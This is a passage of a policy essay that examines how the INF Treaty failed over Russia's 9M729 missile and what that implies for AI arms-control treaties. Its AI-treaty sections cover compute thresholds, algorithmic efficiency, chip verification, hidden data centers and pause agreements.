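Sanctions over the missile came late too. Gottemoeller told the subcommittees in 2015 that the administration was still considering them, more than two years after its first complaint. The United States and the European Union had already imposed heavy sanctions over Crimea, so another set might have added little pressure. But Russia had faced no separate economic penalty for breaking the treaty.

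The military response was larger, but it gave Russia no reason to scrap the missile. McKeon described nearly $1 billion for American forces in Europe, tanks and artillery stored in six eastern European countries, and better defenses against cruise missiles. *U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* (Reif, 2016) describes this as a choice to respond to Russia's behavior in general instead of to the violation alone. This made sense as defense planning after the annexation of Crimea. But McKeon also said that the United States would make these investments whether or not Russia returned to compliance, so Russia could not get them reversed by scrapping the missile.

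Congress wanted a stronger response and had just passed a law requiring work on military options. When Rogers asked McKeon whether the law obliged the Pentagon to start carrying them out, McKeon said he had not studied the wording closely.

In December 2017 the Trump administration did tie its measures to the missile, promising to end its new sanctions and missile research if Russia complied. The offer was better designed, but Russia would have had to destroy missiles that its army was already using. Fourteen months later the White House (2019) cited almost six years of failed diplomacy and gave notice of withdrawal.

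Would an earlier and sharper response have worked? Podvig and Woolf compare the 9M729 dispute with one that ended well. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. The United States raised the violation in 1983, and the Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. The two sides settled the matter around 1989, after the Soviet Union admitted the violation.

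That also took about six years, so patience alone does not explain the different outcomes. The radar violation was easier to prove, because the violation was the radar's location, which a satellite photograph could show. Podvig and Woolf see the main difference as political. A government that wants to keep arms control can find a way to back down, and by 1989 the Soviet leadership wanted to keep it. Putin's government had been complaining about the INF Treaty since 2007, and relations with Washington collapsed in 2014. The American response was slow and poorly targeted, but there is little evidence that a better one would have changed Russia's mind.

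### Proof and secrecy

Russia's standard reply was to ask for more evidence. Coats said Russia did this to find out how the United States had detected the violation. William Keating, a Democratic congressman, said at the 2015 hearing that Russia could deny the charge, ask for details, and learn about American intelligence from the answers.

If Washington had handed over a plot of one long flight, Russian engineers could have compared it with their own records, estimated how precisely the Americans had tracked the missile and perhaps from where, and disguised the next test accordingly. Intercepted communications and human sources would have been even easier to lose. But if Washington gave only a general description, Russian officials could say, as they did for years, that they had no idea which missile it meant.

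An innocent government would have asked for the same details, so the requests prove nothing about Russia's motives. But if the accusation is true, Russia did not need American evidence to identify its own missile. The United States needed to convince its allies and the public. It could show allies its intelligence in private, and Gottemoeller credits this with persuading NATO and America's Asian allies to support the accusation. But it told the public almost nothing until 2017.

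Some of this secrecy was probably excessive. Washington did not publish the name 9M729 until two years after a specialist blog quoted it. Using the name sooner might have led to an earlier Russian admission and would have revealed little, unless the secret was how American analysts had linked the name to the tests.

Nelson proposes responses that take effect almost automatically once a consultative body finds that a state has crossed a line. That would have removed some of the hesitation of 2014 and 2015. But the Special Verification Commission could make no finding without Russia's consent. An outside judge could have made one, but only after seeing the evidence the United States was trying to keep secret.

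### Records that would settle the question

The dates of the truck launches matter most. If American tracking records show that the first one took place in 2011, the agencies recognized the violation almost as soon as they could have. An earlier date would support the view that verification failed, unless internal assessments from 2008 to 2011 show that analysts warned of a violation and their superiors did not act on the warnings. The subcommittees held a closed session after their public hearing in December 2015, and a transcript of it, if one exists, may cover some of this.

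Russian records would show whether anything Washington did had an effect. Novator's original orders would show whether the missile was meant for trucks from the start, as Coats said, or began as a naval project that the army later took over. Production and deployment orders from 2013 to 2016 would show whether the accusation slowed the program and whether anyone in Moscow considered giving up the missile.

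## What the case implies for AI treaties

If the INF Treaty failed because it couldn't keep up with new technology, an AI treaty has poor prospects, since AI changes much faster than missiles do. If Russia simply cheated, the lesson for AI is mostly about enforcement. Nelson leans toward the first reading and draws three lessons. First, weapons technology will keep changing, gradually or in leaps, so a treaty needs ways to adjust to it. Second, some party will probably break the treaty, so verification has to last as long as the treaty and help manage violations. Third, the value of agreements increasingly comes more from the information they supply than from the limits they set.

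The lessons about violations and information fit the 9M729 dispute well. The lesson about technology is harder to support. In the same article, Nelson writes that the treaty "expressly prohibited" the Russian missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weapons had evolved past it. The parties banned ground-launched cruise missiles of this range in 1987, and the Soviet Union destroyed 80 of them. The American charge doesn't depend on any feature invented since then. If missile technology had stopped advancing in 1987, Russia could have rebuilt its old SSC-X-4, and the dispute would have been much the same.

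Nelson (2022) wrote in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* that the treaty "unraveled because of disputes over newer technologies", among them missiles and drones. The dispute over drones is evidence that the treaty's wording had aged, since the two sides never agreed whether its definition of a cruise missile covered them. But neither side left the treaty over drones. Missile and launcher designs used both at sea and on land mattered more, because they helped to disguise the Russian tests and gave Russia its best counter-charge, about the US launchers in Romania. The treaty had been exposed to this problem since 1987, when the negotiators made an exception for testing naval missiles on land because they knew about shared designs.

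In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguishes two ways new technology can disrupt law. Disruption is direct when a new capability doesn't fit existing legal categories, and indirect when the capability changes the risks states face, or their incentives or values. Maas was writing about military AI, so applying his categories to missiles is an inference. Armed drones would be a direct disruption. The growth of missile forces in China, Iran and Pakistan would be an indirect one, because it left the treaty's wording intact but made both parties less willing to be bound by it.

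The indirect kind of technological change did more damage, though it consisted largely of old technology spreading to more countries. Technology therefore contributed to the collapse mainly by changing what the parties wanted, and the breach itself, if the American finding is right, was ordinary cheating.

### A limit that loses its meaning

Limits on missile range hold up well over time, because a missile that can fly 2,000 km threatens the same cities in 2017 as in 1987. Many AI proposals rely instead on a compute threshold, a rule that applies to an AI model once its training uses more than a set number of calculations. That number is an indirect measure of what the model can do, and the relation between the two changes every year.

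Governments have already written such figures into domestic and regional rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁶ operations in an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. Exceeding these thresholds brings extra scrutiny, not a ban. The international agreements discussed below would go further, but all of them are proposals.

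Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations and, as an illustrative rate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year. After three years, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴. A developer could then comply with the treaty and still build the kind of model it was meant to prevent, using less than 4% of the permitted compute.

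A rate of three times a year is within the range of published estimates, but it may be low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models in which the compute needed for fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley that works on AI risk.

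The table applies several of these rates to the example. The last column assumes that an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | H100 chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 4,000 |
| 3× (illustrative) | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 1,200 |
| 10× | 10²³ | about 32 |
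| 60× | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | less than one |

The number of chips matters because inspectors have to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. In the example, a secret cluster would have to be large enough for satellites to detect to break the treaty when it is signed, but three years later a cluster too small to detect reliably could break it, even at the slowest rate in the table.

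The higher rates deserve some suspicion. Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data, including data generated by stronger models, and some from methods that help only at large scale. In one experiment he cites, a newer design cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 on a small run and by a factor of 26 on a run 30 times larger. Both effects suggest that progress would slow under a treaty, though nobody knows by how much, because developers below the threshold would have smaller runs and no new frontier models to learn from.

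Developers can also make a finished model more capable without more training, by letting it work longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none imposes any duty on this use of compute, known as inference. In Maas's terms, this is direct disruption, and it is already happening. Nelson's warning about technology therefore applies better to AI than to the treaty she drew it from.

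### Baker's case for checking chips

In his 2023 study, Baker lists failure to keep pace with technology among the obstacles he doesn't examine, though he notes that a threshold should ideally be updated as training becomes more efficient. He asks whether states could verify a rule at all, and concludes, with qualifications, that they could for training that needs thousands of specialized chips.

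His plan relies on features built into the chips, such as a log of activity that nobody can alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random, then check that those chips were where the owner had declared them and that nobody had tampered with them. The logs would show whether the chips had done anything forbidden, ideally without exposing the model or its training data.

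Baker thinks two preparations would reduce the main difficulties to a level that states managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would need to make the checks secure, private and affordable, and governments would need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend when the political will appeared. He points out that the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at their intermediate-range missile bases before they accepted them for long-range missiles.

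He is optimistic partly because he reads the INF record as a tentative success for monitoring. He bases his warning about inflexible rules mainly on Iraq. Under the safeguards agreements of the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear sites that states declared. Negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret sites and that most countries couldn't produce nuclear fuel on their own. Outsiders discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a weapons program in buildings next to its declared ones.

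The remedy was a new protocol that let inspectors go beyond declared sites. Each country had to ratify it separately, which took years, and some still haven't. Changes that the agency could adopt by majority vote went through faster. Baker could have drawn part of this warning from the INF Treaty, whose inspectors also had no right to visit undeclared sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take up the question he had set aside. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

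- security features inside the chips;
- taps on the traffic between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Much of the hardware for verifying an AI treaty does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested, and a determined state could probably get around it until research advances. No treaty is likely to keep a fixed amount of compute, or a fixed capability, out of reach forever. Verification would let governments watch the most advanced systems and prepare defenses before the same abilities spread. This aim is more modest than that of the INF Treaty, which was meant to ban its missiles indefinitely.

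Chip checks are designed to protect the secrets of the inspected country, while much of the trouble in the 9M729 dispute came from the accuser's need to protect its own. Agreed sensors could help with this problem too, because the accuser could show a reading from a device that both sides already understood. But if spies found a hidden data center, their government would have to choose, as Washington did, between proving the charge and protecting its sources.

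Current plans are also weakest at finding hidden data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found more measures for watching known chips than for finding unknown ones. They cite a survey of public records that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. The survey looked only for large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop.

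### Where missiles and AI differ

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that some critics doubt nuclear history helps at all and see the comparison as a distraction from the features that make AI unusual. CNAS, a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), because AI also has many uses outside the military. The INF parties could destroy their missiles with almost no harm to their civilian economies, but scrapping data centers would damage any country's economy much more.

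Baker accepts several of these differences. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect, and AI training leaves nothing comparable. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to work out what a piece of software did. But a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so new chips should be easier to track than uranium.

The most serious difference between missiles and AI models is that models can be copied. INF inspectors could watch a missile burn and cross it off the list. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the leading openly available models take up about a terabyte, and that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy of one. Training a model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. An AI treaty therefore can't rely on elimination, the part of the INF Treaty that worked best, and would have to stop anyone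 from training dangerous models.

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Maas still thinks the nuclear record is worth studying. He argues that established norms can slow the spread of weapons and that organized communities of experts can help bring about arms control. He also argues that many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents caused by their complexity, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The INF case offers limited support for his point about norms. The ban constrained two countries for three decades, but no others joined when invited in 2007.

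### Rules that can change

The obvious remedy for an aging threshold is to revise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a regular panel of experts, regulators with the power to act quickly, and the use of model capability tests to help set the figure. In the worked example, the panel would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year just to keep it as effective as before. Each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rule and require inspectors to find smaller clusters.

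Barnett concludes that lowering the threshold can't work forever. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, compute rules would probably be useless. He argues that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would also need to restrict some AI research, perhaps by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. The INF Treaty did not restrict research or design.

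Flexible rules can also be weakened, a danger that Baker acknowledges and that worried the negotiators of nuclear safeguards. A government whose companies want to train larger models may appoint experts who find the limit too strict. A treaty could guard against this by letting a majority lower the threshold but requiring every party's consent to raise it. The rule would still loosen whenever the majority failed to act, because a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. A safer treaty would schedule cuts to the threshold and require a vote to stop them. The cuts might prove too fast and catch harmless work, but that would give the parties a reason to meet.

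Nelson's examples show that revision can be slow. Nuclear exporters formed a group to control sensitive technology after India's first nuclear test in 1974, but didn't modernize its control list until the early 1990s. In 2013 another export-control group tried to restrict software for breaking into computer networks. The wording was so broad that it threatened ordinary security work, companies protested, and the United States had to renegotiate it. AI companies own the technology that a treaty would regulate, so they would have the same reasons to resist and more money to spend on it.

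An AI treaty would need more than a standing technical body. The INF Treaty had one, the Special Verification Commission, but it could do nothing without both parties' consent, and the dispute over drones was still open when the treaty ended. An AI body would need its own data and the authority to publish a finding over one party's objection. Major powers may refuse these terms, in which case the body could still prepare technical advice, but nobody should expect it to settle a serious accusation.

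An easier lesson to apply is that inspection rights should last as long as the treaty. The INF inspections expired long before the treaty did. Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites, as they have under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which was adopted after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. Military data centers would be the hardest to inspect, and Barnett expects some states to keep inspectors out of them.

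Baker and colleagues suggest responding to a suspected breach in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer checks, demand that particular clusters pause, and impose partial penalties. The United States had few such options between complaining to Russia and leaving the INF Treaty. A temporary pause is especially attractive while the evidence is unclear, because the owner can switch the chips back on if the suspicion proves wrong. Agreeing on the steps in advance would make it harder for a government to put off a response, as the Obama administration did.

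Delay may do much more harm with AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could catch up with the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months at the start, but only 5.74 months after two years. Once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

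These figures come from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but they show why a long pause is difficult. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, would have the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Such an agreement could hardly survive a dispute as slow as the one over the 9M729, in which American officials took about two and a half years to go from first suspicion to public accusation. In Gan's example, a rival that began cheating on the day of the first suspicion would have caught up before the accusation.
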